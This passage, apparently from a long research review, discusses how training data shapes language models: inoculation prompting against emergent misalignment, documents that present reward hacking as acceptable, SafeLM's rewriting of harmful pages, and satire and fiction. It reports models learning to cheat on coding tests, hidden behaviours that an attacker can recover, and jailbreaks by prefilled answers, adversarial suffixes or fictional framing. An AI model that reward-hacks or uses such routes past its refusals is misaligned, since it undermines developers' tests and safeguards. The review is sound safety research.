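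When the researchers repeated that instruction at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own replies, and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The model trained on its own replies gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the instruction or under the opposite instruction. Training on its own replies also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably, but not Qwen3-32B.

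Written reasoning also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Qwen's wrong answers was misaligned 18.4% of the time under the training instruction. The rate was 6.3% when Qwen had reasoned before answering but the researchers removed the reasoning, and 3.1% when they left it in. The reasoning typically includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, so the stated intent appears again just before the behaviour.

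These results fit the explanation based on surprise. When a model writes an answer in response to an instruction, the instruction already makes that answer likely. Across a range of datasets for DeepSeek and Qwen, Dubiński and colleagues found that the less probability the model had assigned to its training data, the more misaligned it was under trigger prompts. They think this partly explains why Anthropic's results look better than theirs, since production training uses a model's own reasoning and answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues also added a permissive prompt to finished transcripts and fine-tuned on them, but misalignment remained, especially in tasks where the model acts as an agent.

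Harmful web text is at the unfavourable end of this range. No developer instructed Hale or the angry neighbour to write their sentences, and a model would seldom word them that way.

### Attempts to close the gap

Ordinary inoculation gives a model no examples of good behaviour without the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added such examples in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They repeated the 5% of their data that they knew to be clean until it made up a quarter of the training data, and paired it with varied prompts that did not ask for the bad behaviour, including some that forbade it. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. Averaged over six combinations of model and behaviour, this stratified version led to less of the bad behaviour than ordinary inoculation and preserved more of the good.

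Mislabelling a clean example as bad did little harm, but mislabelling a bad example as clean let the model learn the bad behaviour. For harmful text, this favours a cautious filter that attaches the inoculation prompt to uncertain examples too.

Stratified models still misbehave if a user types the inoculation prompt, which is ordinary English. Africa and Holmes replaced it with an invented token that no user can type. They first taught a frozen model what the token meant, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad behaviour. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt and deleted it before deployment. When a user typed the English instruction, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned after stratified prompting, compared with at most 8% after training with the token.

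Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour behind an input that users can't easily reach, rather than removing it. An attacker with access to the model's weights could find text that brought much of it back in Gemma and OLMo models, though not in Qwen.

The method also failed on harassment, the behaviour most like Hale's. When prompts did not request abuse, Qwen's average harassment score was 0.25 without inoculation, 0.18 with stratified prompting and 0.20 with the token. In OLMo, both methods raised the score from 0.09 to about 0.20. A rival method, which stores whatever a model learns from flagged examples in separate parameters and then deletes them, lowered the score to about 0.04 in both models, but it tended to lose more of the behaviour the developers wanted to keep.

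O'Brien and colleagues used midtraining documents to give an invented token its meaning. Ordinary inoculation prompting left the model less inclined to give risky advice than their method did, and about equally misaligned on other questions, so the midtraining stage brought no benefit.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, used an adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights, instead of words. They trained it to show only the bad behaviour, then attached it while they trained a second adapter on the real data. Because the bad behaviour was already present, training pushed the second adapter less towards learning it. They then kept only the second adapter. In three experiments where inoculation prompting created accidental triggers, the simplest version of this method created none. However, it retained less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting, and the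 averages over all nine experiments have wide margins of error.

Adapters also work where inoculation prompts fail. In one experiment, a model that had already had safety training was fine-tuned on data containing hate speech. It refused to write hate speech even under the inoculation prompt, so the prompt did not make the examples less surprising and failed to protect the model, while the adapter succeeded. Wichers and colleagues could reduce abuse with prompts because they started from a base model, which had not been trained to refuse. A developer who tried to inoculate a finished assistant against Hale's speeches with a prompt would probably run into the same refusals.

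### Approval in documents instead of prompts

Developers can't add an instruction to training that someone else will do later, so Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could give a model the benign interpretation beforehand. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. They then rewarded the model for passing deliberately incorrect coding tests, so that it learned to cheat.

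Once the model that had read the documents learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never read them. On a misalignment score averaged over ten measures, its training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without the documents. This happened even though the documents had seemed to work, in that the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended its view in debate and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did. A sentence in the training prompt saying that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour "in this case" did prevent the misalignment.

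Jose and Stastny think that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. To test this, they wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already make. After learning to cheat, the model justified its moral choices by their consequences significantly more often. Pretraining had presumably taught it a strong link between cheating and bad character, and the documents approving of cheating may even have strengthened that link by discussing the two together. One of these approving documents opens with a well-known case of an AI exploiting a flaw in a boat-racing game and presents it as a warning, before explaining how researchers came to value such exploits.

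The experiment used one model and one set of coding tasks, and 200 million tokens is small compared with a pretraining corpus. Even so, it distinguishes what a model says about a behaviour from how practising that behaviour changes the model. Similarly, a model could learn from tolerant essays to speak kindly of Norlanders, yet turn hostile to them if later training rewarded it for giving their rental applications lower scores.

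### Spread, context and learning

On this evidence, stated intent mainly changes how far a behaviour spreads. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o learned to write insecure code whether or not anyone had asked for it, but a stated reason kept most of the malice out of their ordinary answers. The reason also affects when the malice appears, because the model partly ties it to the circumstances of its training. A habit disappeared from ordinary answers only when the instruction named it, as with Spanish, and even then the model may have kept it for suitable prompts. Nadaf's results suggest that a small model may show no benefit.

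A request does more than a disclaimer to limit what a model learns. Surprise can't fully explain this, since the models in *Believe It or Not* learned even claims that the disclaimers had summarised in advance. Two other differences may matter. Those disclaimers accompanied factual claims, while inoculation has mostly targeted habits and character traits. The disclaimers also mostly stood at the top of documents, while an inoculation prompt is a request that the assistant then carries out.

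A published copy of Hale's speech is a document that contains a factual claim, and nobody asked for it. Both features make it closer to the cases where framing failed. When an assistant writes a similar speech because a history teacher asked for one, the result is closer to the cases where framing worked. Fine-tuning on many such replies should leave the assistant's ordinary opinion of Norlanders mostly intact, but developers would need to test it with prompts about history lessons as well as neutral ones.

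## Rewriting harmful web text in a critical or educational voice

Stating an intent works best when an assistant is answering someone, but most harmful web text isn't a reply to anyone. A developer can still have a model rewrite the document so that a teacher or a parent explains the harmful content and what is wrong with it. This is called recontextualization. Maini and colleagues made the main attempt at it at pretraining scale, training SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 600 billion tokens. Their method combined their harmfulness tag with new text that a language model wrote from harmful pages.

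### From a harmful page to a lesson

Maini and colleagues first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They had GPT-4o-mini score a sample using a detailed rubric, then trained a small classifier on the results. Qwen 2.5 7B also scored the pages with the rubric, and each page received the higher of the classifier's and Qwen's scores. A page gets a 3 for a prejudiced remark without aggressive intent, a 4 for a slur or a conspiracy theory, and a 5 for hate speech or a threat. The rubric includes an instruction to consider context and tone, but no level separates making a prejudiced remark from quoting one, so the report on Councillor Hale's rally could easily receive the same 3 as the hostile post.

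Taking the higher score catches more harm but raises more false alarms. When Minder and colleagues rechecked ratings from the classifier that Maini's group released, they kept few of the most severe ones and lowered 85% of the 3s and 98% of the 4s. So many of the pages that were turned into SafeLM's lessons about harm were probably fairly ordinary.

What happened next depended on the score:

- Pages scored 0 stayed as they were.
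- Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 in an educational style.
- Pages scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses. Llama then turned those conversations into articles about the ethics involved.

The rewriting prompts came in twelve styles, including a podcast script, a textbook chapter, a children's video and a chat between friends. The published prompts all have an audience or characters of middle-school age. When the researchers asked for a summary with a cautious preamble in early versions, the model left out important details. When they asked for a disclaimer, the output was wordy and still left out key points. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked best. The final prompts tell the model to keep every core idea, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and make each sentence safe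 even when read alone.

That last rule avoids two problems with next-word training. If a sentence is harmless by itself, it doesn't matter whether a split between training sequences cuts off its introduction, or whether the objection comes before or after it. But the rule also prevents almost all quotation of harmful text. "Norlanders are thieves" is not harmless by itself, so the rewriter can't quote it even to reject it, and has to write something like "Some people have said unfair things about Norlanders."

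One of the paper's examples starts from a gallery caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, the picture shows two of the three Black victims still hanging and the third on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page is mostly a comment form. In the rewritten version, a child sees the picture and asks a parent about it. The parent calls lynchings "a very painful part of our history" and connects them with racism.

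The part of the conversation that Maini and colleagues print leaves out Duluth, the date, the number of victims and the souvenir trade, and it mentions trees, which are not in the caption. The caption was a neutral description, so in this case the rewriting added disapproval but had no endorsement of lynching to remove.

In each refusal, the user asks for something that contains the page's harmful element, and the assistant declines without judging the user, explains why, and may suggest an alternative. For variety, Maini and colleagues replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations such as student and teacher. The moral-education articles use the third person, and their prompt calls for the ethical principle instead of the specific request. An article derived from Hale's speech might explain why it is wrong to judge people by their origin, without mentioning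 Hale or the Norlanders.

### Adding the parts one at a time

Maini and colleagues trained a series of models to measure how much each part contributed. After post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, even a model with ordinary pretraining refused nearly all such requests. The researchers therefore compared attack success after fine-tuning the models on school maths problems, as in their test of the tag.

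| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral-education articles added | 20.0% | −5.1 |

The model trained on only the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had already reported that models pretrained on the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity.

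Rewriting appears twice as effective when compared with the safe-only model as when compared with the raw one. The difference from raw data, about five points, is the relevant one for a developer who currently filters nothing. Maini and colleagues say moral education gave the largest gain, but in their own figures it gave the smallest of the three additions. They also added the parts in only one order, and a part might contribute more or less if it came first.

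They argue for rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them partly because a model should know that the Holocaust happened. But their benchmarks show hardly any loss from deletion. Over nine standard tests, the safe-only model averaged 42.7% and the raw-data model 42.8%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the model with rewritten pages scored 33.0%, slightly below the safe-only model's 34.6%. These general tests may contain few questions about atrocities or propaganda, so they could miss the knowledge that rewriting is meant to save.

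### Why the result says little about stance

Rewriting changed the harmful words, the speaker, the attitude and the amount of text at once. The sentence rule removed the words. The new speaker was often a patient adult explaining things to children, which is close to a chatbot's voice, so the persona selection model would predict some effect on the assistant whatever the adult thought of lynching. A caption of a few lines became a long conversation, and the rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens. No model in the series was trained on the original harmful sentences inside a critical frame, or on gentle rewrites without the moral, so any of the four changes could have produced the five points.

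Adding the raw harmful pages to the safe ones lowered the attack rate by 5.0 points compared with training on the safe pages alone, while using the rewritten pages lowered it by 10.2 points. This suggests that exposure to harmful text, without any added critical or educational framing, gave roughly half of the advantage that rewriting had over deletion. The comparison is loose because the raw data also included pages scored 4 and 5, which the rewritten set left out.

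The refusals need no explanation in terms of stance. They demonstrate the very behaviour that the test measures, in much the same format.

Attack success also measures compliance with requests, not the views a model has adopted. A model could decline to write a phishing email or a threat and still mark down rental applications with Norlander names. The judge that scored the answers also had instructions not to count text that only analyses or discusses a harmful behaviour as a successful attack. This is sensible, but a model trained on classroom scripts therefore passes if it responds to a dangerous request with a lesson on the subject, even though training may have changed its manner of speaking much more than its opinions.

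Refusing too readily would also lower attack success. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals, but their check used only 300 harmless requests, while the test in which SafeLM refused 33.2% used almost 1,200. SafeLM also scored lowest on Minder and colleagues' test of choosing actions that comply with a constitution, although it had trained on ten times as many tokens as the models it was compared with. This is weak evidence against SafeLM, because it had never trained on that constitution and the other small models scored not far above guessing. Still, the result gives no sign that the lessons taught SafeLM moral judgement that carries over to new situations.

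### When to introduce the rewritten text

Maini's group then tested whether timing matters in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They introduced the same kinds of rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run. Until then, each model trained only on safe pages. A fourth model trained on safe pages throughout.

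With ordinary text generation, the safe-only model was again the least safe before post-training. Starting after 20% or 60% of the run produced the safest models both before and after post-training. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 0% or 20% gave the best results. The search procedure that uses the harmfulness tag mostly worked best when the tags were present from the start. However, the models that started at 20% or 60% best resisted an attack that searches for a string of characters which, when added to a request, makes the model comply.

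These results partly answer the objection about the amount of text. A model that starts at 60% trains on far less rewritten text than one that starts at 0%, so if the amount alone produced the benefit, the earliest start should always work best. Sam and colleagues make this argument but acknowledge that timing and amount vary together in their design. Concentrating the same rewritten pages in an early, middle or late stretch of training would separate timing from amount. Because rewritten text and refusals were always introduced together, the study also can't show which of them worked better when delayed.

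Other new results are hard to reconcile with the old ones. On TriviaQA, the model with interventions from the start scored 12.7% and the safe-only model scored 6.0%, which suggests that rewriting does preserve facts. In the first study, the safe-only model scored 34.6% and adding rewritten text didn't help. The models and training recipes are supposed to be much the same, so the large gap between the two safe-only scores probably means that the tests were set up differently. Neither result settles whether rewriting preserves facts.

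An earlier start also slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. This is consistent with the 33.2% figure, which Minder and colleagues measured on prompts that sound dangerous.

### A critical rewrite that did worse than deletion

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested rewriting in an invented world where they controlled everything the model read. They made up drugs and their effects, some safe and some dangerous. A sentence saying a drug leads to heart failure counts as ordinary medical information, since patients need to know about side effects. A sentence that starts from heart failure and names a drug that causes it counts as harmful, because it tells someone how to hurt a person.

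The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of such sentences. They deleted the harmful sentences for one model, and for another they rewrote them with a template that describes the unsafe outcome as dangerous. After both models had learned to refuse harmful questions, the researchers attacked them in two ways. One attack wrote the first word or marker of the answer for the model, to make it less likely to begin with a refusal. The other fine-tuned the model on harmless data.

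| Treatment of harmful sentences | Attack success, answer started for the model | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten as dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |

Deleting the harmful sentences wasn't enough either, since the model could often infer the harmful direction from the ordinary ones. When the researchers also deleted all remaining sentences about a dangerous effect, the attacks almost always failed, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Their proposed method deletes the harmful sentences and trains the model to pause regularly and judge whether the text so far is safe. It reduced the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%.

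Rewriting worked better than deletion in SafeLM but worse in Li's experiment, probably because of what the rewriting kept. A rewrite that describes heart failure as dangerous but still names the drug that causes it can teach the model that connection. Maini's rewriter worked with looser material and blurred the details, as it did with the Duluth postcard. Compliance in Li's experiment also depends on knowing one specific fact, while many of the requests put to SafeLM test a general willingness to help with harm.

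If a rewriter keeps the content of Hale's accusation, as in "Hale falsely accused the Norlanders of theft", the text still links the Norlanders with theft, but now includes an objection. If the rewriter replaces the accusation with a vague phrase such as "unkind things about a group", the model learns nothing against the Norlanders, but also nothing that would help it recognise and answer the accusation.

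### Toxic text that makes later correction easier

Models may get some of the benefit of training on harmful text even when it isn't written in a critical voice. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The forum's share of the training data ranged from 0% to 25%. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which finds the directions in a model's activations that correspond to toxicity and pushes the activations away from them as the model writes.

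The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for what the models wrote in response to prompts about 13 demographic groups.

| Correction applied | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
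| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it before any correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. The difference was slight for ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit of steering was greatest when forum text made up around 10% of the training data, and it shrank as that share grew.

The researchers suggest that a model that has read little abuse has no separate representation of it, so toxicity shares its directions with unrelated concepts, and steering against it damages them too. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations did detect toxicity more accurately in the model with 25% forum text, but only by about one percentage point on average. Strong steering raised the loss on ordinary web text from about 2.6 in both models to 3.23 in the model with 4chan text and 2.88 in the clean one. Weak steering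 barely raised the loss, and the 4chan model still had a large advantage at that strength.

Most 4chan users presumably write in their own voices, with no critic to explain what is wrong with their posts, so the critical frame can't be the reason these models were easier to correct. Tice and colleagues similarly found that spreading documents about misaligned AI through pretraining left a model better behaved after post-training than ordinary text did. SafeLM's rewritten pages may likewise have helped partly because they taught the model what harmful subjects look like. However, a developer who publishes the uncorrected model publishes a more toxic one, and the toxicity scores came from Perspective, which often flags text that quotes abuse in order to condemn it.

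### What an experiment on the frame would keep fixed

Maini's series lacks two of the texts needed to isolate the frame. The table shows how the cases relate to each other, with the Norlanders as the subject.

| | Author endorses the accusation | Author condemns it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence kept word for word | Hostile post | Rebuttal that quotes the accusation |
| Harmful sentence softened | Polite insinuation | Lesson for schoolchildren |

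Rewriting raw pages changes both the words and the attitude, which is roughly a move from the top left cell to the bottom right. The match is only rough because many raw pages, like the postcard caption, endorse nothing. The effect of the frame is the difference between two cells in the same row.

Documents within a row should repeat the accusation equally often and have similar lengths, as in the comparison of five Norlander-trained copies. The accusation should also appear in the same positions, and the documents should match in genre, come from the same generating model, and enter training at the same point. If the rebuttal cites the Norlanders' conviction rate, the hostile author should cite it too and dismiss it. The models also need identical post-training, and the test should count how often they comply with harmful requests and ask them about Norlanders with no frame in the question.

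Training another model on classroom scripts and family conversations about harmless subjects, such as volcanoes, would help. If that model became as hard to attack as SafeLM, the gain would have come from the patient adult voice rather than from disapproval of harm.

The experiment would take a moderate amount of compute. Minder and colleagues report that pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 790 GPU-hours. Three training runs on each of five sets of documents, to allow for chance, would take about 12,000 GPU-hours, not counting the generation of the text.

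## Fiction, satire and irony, where author and speaker differ

An experiment that sorts documents by whether their authors endorse or condemn an accusation needs authors who make their attitude clear, and many don't. A columnist who jokes that Norlanders are thieves writes the same sentence as a hostile neighbour who means it, and a novelist who has Captain Vorse say it may never comment on it. A model can infer these authors' attitudes only from the rest of the text and what it already knows.

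### Irony as an echo

Irony is traditionally defined as saying one thing and meaning the opposite. In *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (1981), the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson proposed instead that an ironist echoes a thought she attributes to somebody else and shows that she finds it foolish. Suppose Mary says "It's lovely weather" to Peter in a downpour. Peter can see the rain, so Mary doesn't need to tell him the weather is awful. She is repeating the hope of a fine day in order to mock it.

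The echo can be very loose. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, give the example of someone who promises to be ready at five at the latest and gets the reply "You're so punctual!" The reply echoes an ideal of punctuality that nearly everyone shares, without repeating any of the promise.

Irony has no quotation marks because they enclose somebody's words, and an ironist often has only a thought to echo. Sperber (1984), in *Verbal Irony*, describes irony as an implicit mention of a meaning, combined with a derogatory attitude to it. The critics who repeated false claims without quotation marks added words such as "inaccurate", but an ironist can leave out both the marks and any words of disapproval.

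The account also explains why irony usually criticizes by seeming to praise. A speaker can always echo common hopes, such as good weather, but she can echo a negative opinion only if her listeners know that somebody holds it. Sperber and Wilson imagine a tennis player, John, who reaches a semi-final. "John was certainly knocked out early" is ironical if somebody predicted an early defeat, but falls flat if nobody did. The Norlander column echoes a negative opinion, so its readers have to know that some people accuse Norlanders of theft. A model trained on few other texts about Norlanders lacks that knowledge, and may take the first sentence as a plain accusation.

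Sometimes the text alone doesn't show that a speaker is being ironic. A mother who looks into a filthy bedroom and says "I love children who keep their rooms clean" believes what she says. Her remark is ironic because the room is dirty, which a transcript of her words would not show.

Irony also comes in degrees. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony repeats that Brutus is an honourable man, more ironically each time, so the same words express a different stance by the end of the speech. Sperber and Wilson expect some utterances to be neither clearly ironical nor clearly sincere. Neither "endorsing" nor "condemning" is a correct label for those utterances.

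A rival theory holds that ironists pretend to be someone foolish. Sperber replies that pretence may describe parody but does not explain many kinds of irony, and Wilson has since argued that standard irony requires an echo but no pretence. The Norlander column seems to use both echo and pretence, since its first sentence echoes the accusation and its invented narrator then counts a wedding as a theft.

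### Poe's law and deliberate ambiguity

In 2005, during an argument about creationism on a Christian internet forum, a user named Nathan Poe wrote that a parody of a creationist will always fool somebody unless it includes a winking smiley or some other obvious sign of humour. People now call this Poe's law and apply it to extreme views of every kind. Poe meant accidental misunderstanding, but a writer can also create the ambiguity on purpose.

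The neo-Nazi website The Daily Stormer had a policy of making sincere hatred look like joking. HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook* describes a 17-page style guide for the site's writers that leaked in 2017. The Forward's *Leaked Playbook Shows How The Daily Stormer Makes Anti-Semitism Cool* quotes the guide's advice that outsiders "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not". The guide's author then calls this a ploy and states that he does want to murder Jews. According to Salon (2017), the guide also told writers to make racial slurs sound "half-joking". They were to keep the tone light because open rage makes most people uncomfortable.

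The guide also recommended long block quotations from mainstream news articles, so that the site would borrow some of the articles' credibility. Because the bigots on such a page are quoting reporters, much of the wording is ordinary journalism, and a filter that scores vocabulary could easily rate the page as milder than it is.

Under Poe's law, readers can therefore mistake a satirist for a bigot or a bigot for a joker. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting viral misinformation, treats this as a limit on any classifier that sees only wording. Satire and misinformation both use loaded emotion, villains and claims that nobody could disprove, though their authors have opposite aims. A language model can do better if it recognises the publication or the author, but the Stormer's writers were trying to mislead human readers who also knew the source.

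### Learning from a joke of uncertain sincerity

Suppose a model allows for only two possible writers of the Norlander column, a sincere bigot and a satirist. Before reading, it gives them chances b and s. The probability it assigns to the column is then:

p(column) = b × p(column | bigot) + s × p(column | satirist)

After reading, Bayes' rule gives the chance r that the writer is sincere:

r = b × p(column | bigot) ÷ p(column)

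Training raises p(column), and the adjustment divides in the same proportion. A share r makes the bigot, as the model represents him, more likely to write this column, and the remaining 1 − r does the same for the satirist. If r is 0.6, training on a hundred such columns would change the model's bigot about as much as training on sixty columns that the model gave no chance of being satire. If r is higher than b, training also raises the probability the model assigns to bigots in general.

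The share depends on whether the model detects the joke. In this example with invented numbers, the model starts at 60% after the first sentence.

| Part of the column | How much likelier from a satirist than from a bigot | Chance that the writer is sincere, after this part |
|---|---|---|
| "Norlanders are thieves." | | 0.60 |
| The parking space and the seat on the tram | 3 times | 0.33 |
| The wedding and the cousin | 50 times | 0.01 |

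If the model recognizes the joke in the line about the cousin, it assigns about 1% of the adjustment to the bigot. If it doesn't, and treats the line as equally likely from either writer, the bigot's share stays at 33%. If the training sequence ends after the first sentence, the share is 60%.

In this idealised calculation, the joke changes how the whole column counts, including the first sentence. A real network doesn't contain two neatly separated writers. Because the joke comes after "thieves", some of the adjustment for that word probably still strengthens the model's imitation of the bigot, even if the model recognises the satire perfectly.

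The calculation also works in reverse for the Stormer, whose propaganda is sincere. If a model assigns a 60% probability to one of its articles being a joke, most of what the model learns from that article shapes its representation of humorous writers. That may be the worse outcome, because a joking voice is probably closer to a friendly assistant's than a furious one is.

### How well models recognise satire, sarcasm and trolling

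Leading models explain satire almost perfectly when they know it is satire. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, collected 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from its Australian counterpart, The Betoota Advocate. They asked models to identify the real event, person or habit behind each article and explain the joke. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5. On 100 Australian articles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 4.5 for identifying the target and 5.0 for explaining the joke. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged around 2 for identifying the target.

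The small models often restated the articles' invented people and events as fact. When asked what type of unreliable narrator each article used, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B usually chose the naif, who doesn't see what is wrong with the events he reports. Mistral 7B usually chose the madman, who is absurdly upset about trifles. All three were given the same articles, so their answers reflect the models more than the satire.

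A prompt that led the small models through the narrator's surface account, the implied author's real view and the gap between the two improved their explanations in 16 of 17 comparisons. A prompt that gave the same steps in plain words, without the literary theory, usually did as well or better.

The model made these errors by misjudging an article in its prompt. An assistant that searches the web, retrieves a satirical page and repeats its claims makes the same kind of mistake, and a model that interpreted text better would avoid it without any change to the training data. To show that satire had taught a model something false, researchers would have to ask about the claim with no article in the prompt and search switched off, then trace the answer to the satirical source. Gupta and colleagues did not test this. Since disclaimers weakened belief only in egregious claims, a deadpan article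 about a plausible event is probably more likely than an absurd one to leave a model with a false belief.

Satire is much harder to recognize without the surrounding article. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single sentences from Romanian satirical and factual news, with names replaced by generic tags and some words translated into English, German, French or Italian. GPT-5 mini scored 69.5% and Gemma 4 31B scored 68.1% on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives the two classes equal weight. Older open models scored between 37% and 55%. Fine-tuning raised Gemma to 72.6% on the human-checked part of the data. The task is harder than ordinary reading, but a classifier that scores a corpus sentence by sentence works under similar conditions.

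Sarcasm affects hate speech detection differently in small classifiers and language models. *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) collects 479 entries from a Turkish discussion site. In one sarcastic entry, the writer seems to defend Syrian refugees at a beach, saying that they are our brothers and that the war has tired them out. Classifiers fine-tuned on ordinary hate speech missed more of the hateful entries when they were sarcastic. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B caught most of the sarcastic hateful entries but also flagged many sarcastic entries that weren't hateful. Using these language models to clean a corpus would therefore remove more harmless mockery than using the small classifiers, but would leave in less sarcastic bigotry.

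People also find sarcasm hard to identify. Before they discussed their disagreements, the three Turkish annotators had an agreement score of 0.76 for hate speech and 0.66 for sarcasm, where 1 means perfect agreement. If native speakers disagree about whether a post is sarcastic, a model's estimate of a 60% chance that it is sincere may be correct.

Newer detectors still miss mild mockery. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online hostility in arguments about AI, a detector missed 24 of the 112 posts that people had labelled toxic. Ten of the missed posts used sarcasm or mild derision towards a person or group.

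Measurements of trolling depend heavily on the definition. *@GrokSet* (2026) covers public conversations with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Its AI judge was instructed to count a conversation as trolling if it contained sarcasm, bad-faith questions or clear misinformation, or if someone meant to provoke. That rule would classify the Norlander columnist as a troll, so the resulting rate is weak evidence of whether a model can distinguish mockery from malice.

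The opposite mistake can mislead anyone who asks a model about an unpleasant source. The scoring guide in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has a category for summaries that describe a sincere document as satire, fiction or a thought experiment instead of reporting its claims. A model that summarised Councillor Hale's speech as a parody would make her look harmless.

### What characters teach

Novels make up a large part of many training sets. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) cite the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. They also compared two versions of BERT, an early language model, one trained on Wikipedia alone and one on Wikipedia plus novels. The novels mainly affected how the model produced characters.

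Roland and So, drawing on the literary theorist James Phelan, say that a reader of fiction follows the characters as people with aims of their own while remembering that somebody invented them for a purpose. A language model has reason to track both the character and the author, just as it does with a quoted bigot and the reporter quoting him. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story continued by a version of Claude without post-training. In it, David writes Linda a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the same job, but the story's implicit author need not approve of him.

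Even when a model keeps track of characters, their opinions can influence the assistant. In one experiment, *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 on stories in which one character argued that either future generations or people alive today should take moral priority, while another asked questions. When the characters who favoured future generations always had some link to an elite university, the assistant later took their side in 54.8% of its free-form answers. It took that side in 21.1% when the elite characters held the opposite view and 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random, compared with 25.2% for the original model.

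The debates also had a separate effect. When choosing between two invented charities, the original GPT-4.1 picked the one for future generations 16.3% of the time, compared with 69.2% after training on the stories with randomly assigned universities. A novel in which two characters argue about the Norlanders may therefore change how a model trained on it answers questions about them, even if the novelist takes no side.

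Real novels probably affect a model less than these stories did, since the researchers used thousands of stories on a single theme. When they mixed similar stories with other text to resemble pretraining, the characters' habits carried over to a base model much less strongly.

### A villain on request

A model can learn to produce hostile speech from novels, histories and news alone, so deleting every sincere hostile post from the corpus would not remove that ability. To predict Captain Vorse's next line, the model has to give a high probability to the kind of thing Vorse says. A user who asks for Hale's speech supplies much the same context as a report of her rally, so the model produces the kind of speech that such a report would quote.

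Imitating a prejudiced speaker is the right behaviour for many requests. A history teacher who asks what a nativist politician might have told a crowd needs a speech that shows her class how such people argued, and a polite speech would misinform them. A novelist whose villain despises Norlanders needs dialogue that shows it, because respectful dialogue would ruin the character.

In Goffman's terms, the assistant composes Vorse's words, but Vorse is committed to them. The assistant's stance is easier to see in the choices it makes without being asked. Suppose a user requests a story about a village wedding, and the assistant has the only Norlander in it steal the silver. The story expresses the accusation that Norlanders steal even if no character says anything hostile. Under the satire researchers' distinction between narrator and implied author, a story's implied author can be humane even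 when a speaker is vicious, or prejudiced even when every speaker is polite.

Writing one scene doesn't change the model's parameters, but the scene becomes part of the prompt for the rest of the conversation, and the model may continue a harmful pattern in it. If developers later train on the transcript, Vorse's lines become training data as part of the assistant's own replies. The stories about human helpers that changed GPT-4.1 were in the same format.

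*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that training on insecure code, besides making the Assistant darker, damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. One sign was that repeated answers to the same question under the same persona varied more. Such a model might write a less convincing Vorse and be a less reliable assistant.

Fictional framing can also weaken a model's refusals, so content is not necessarily safe just because it is requested as a story.

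### Harmful text inside ordinary tasks

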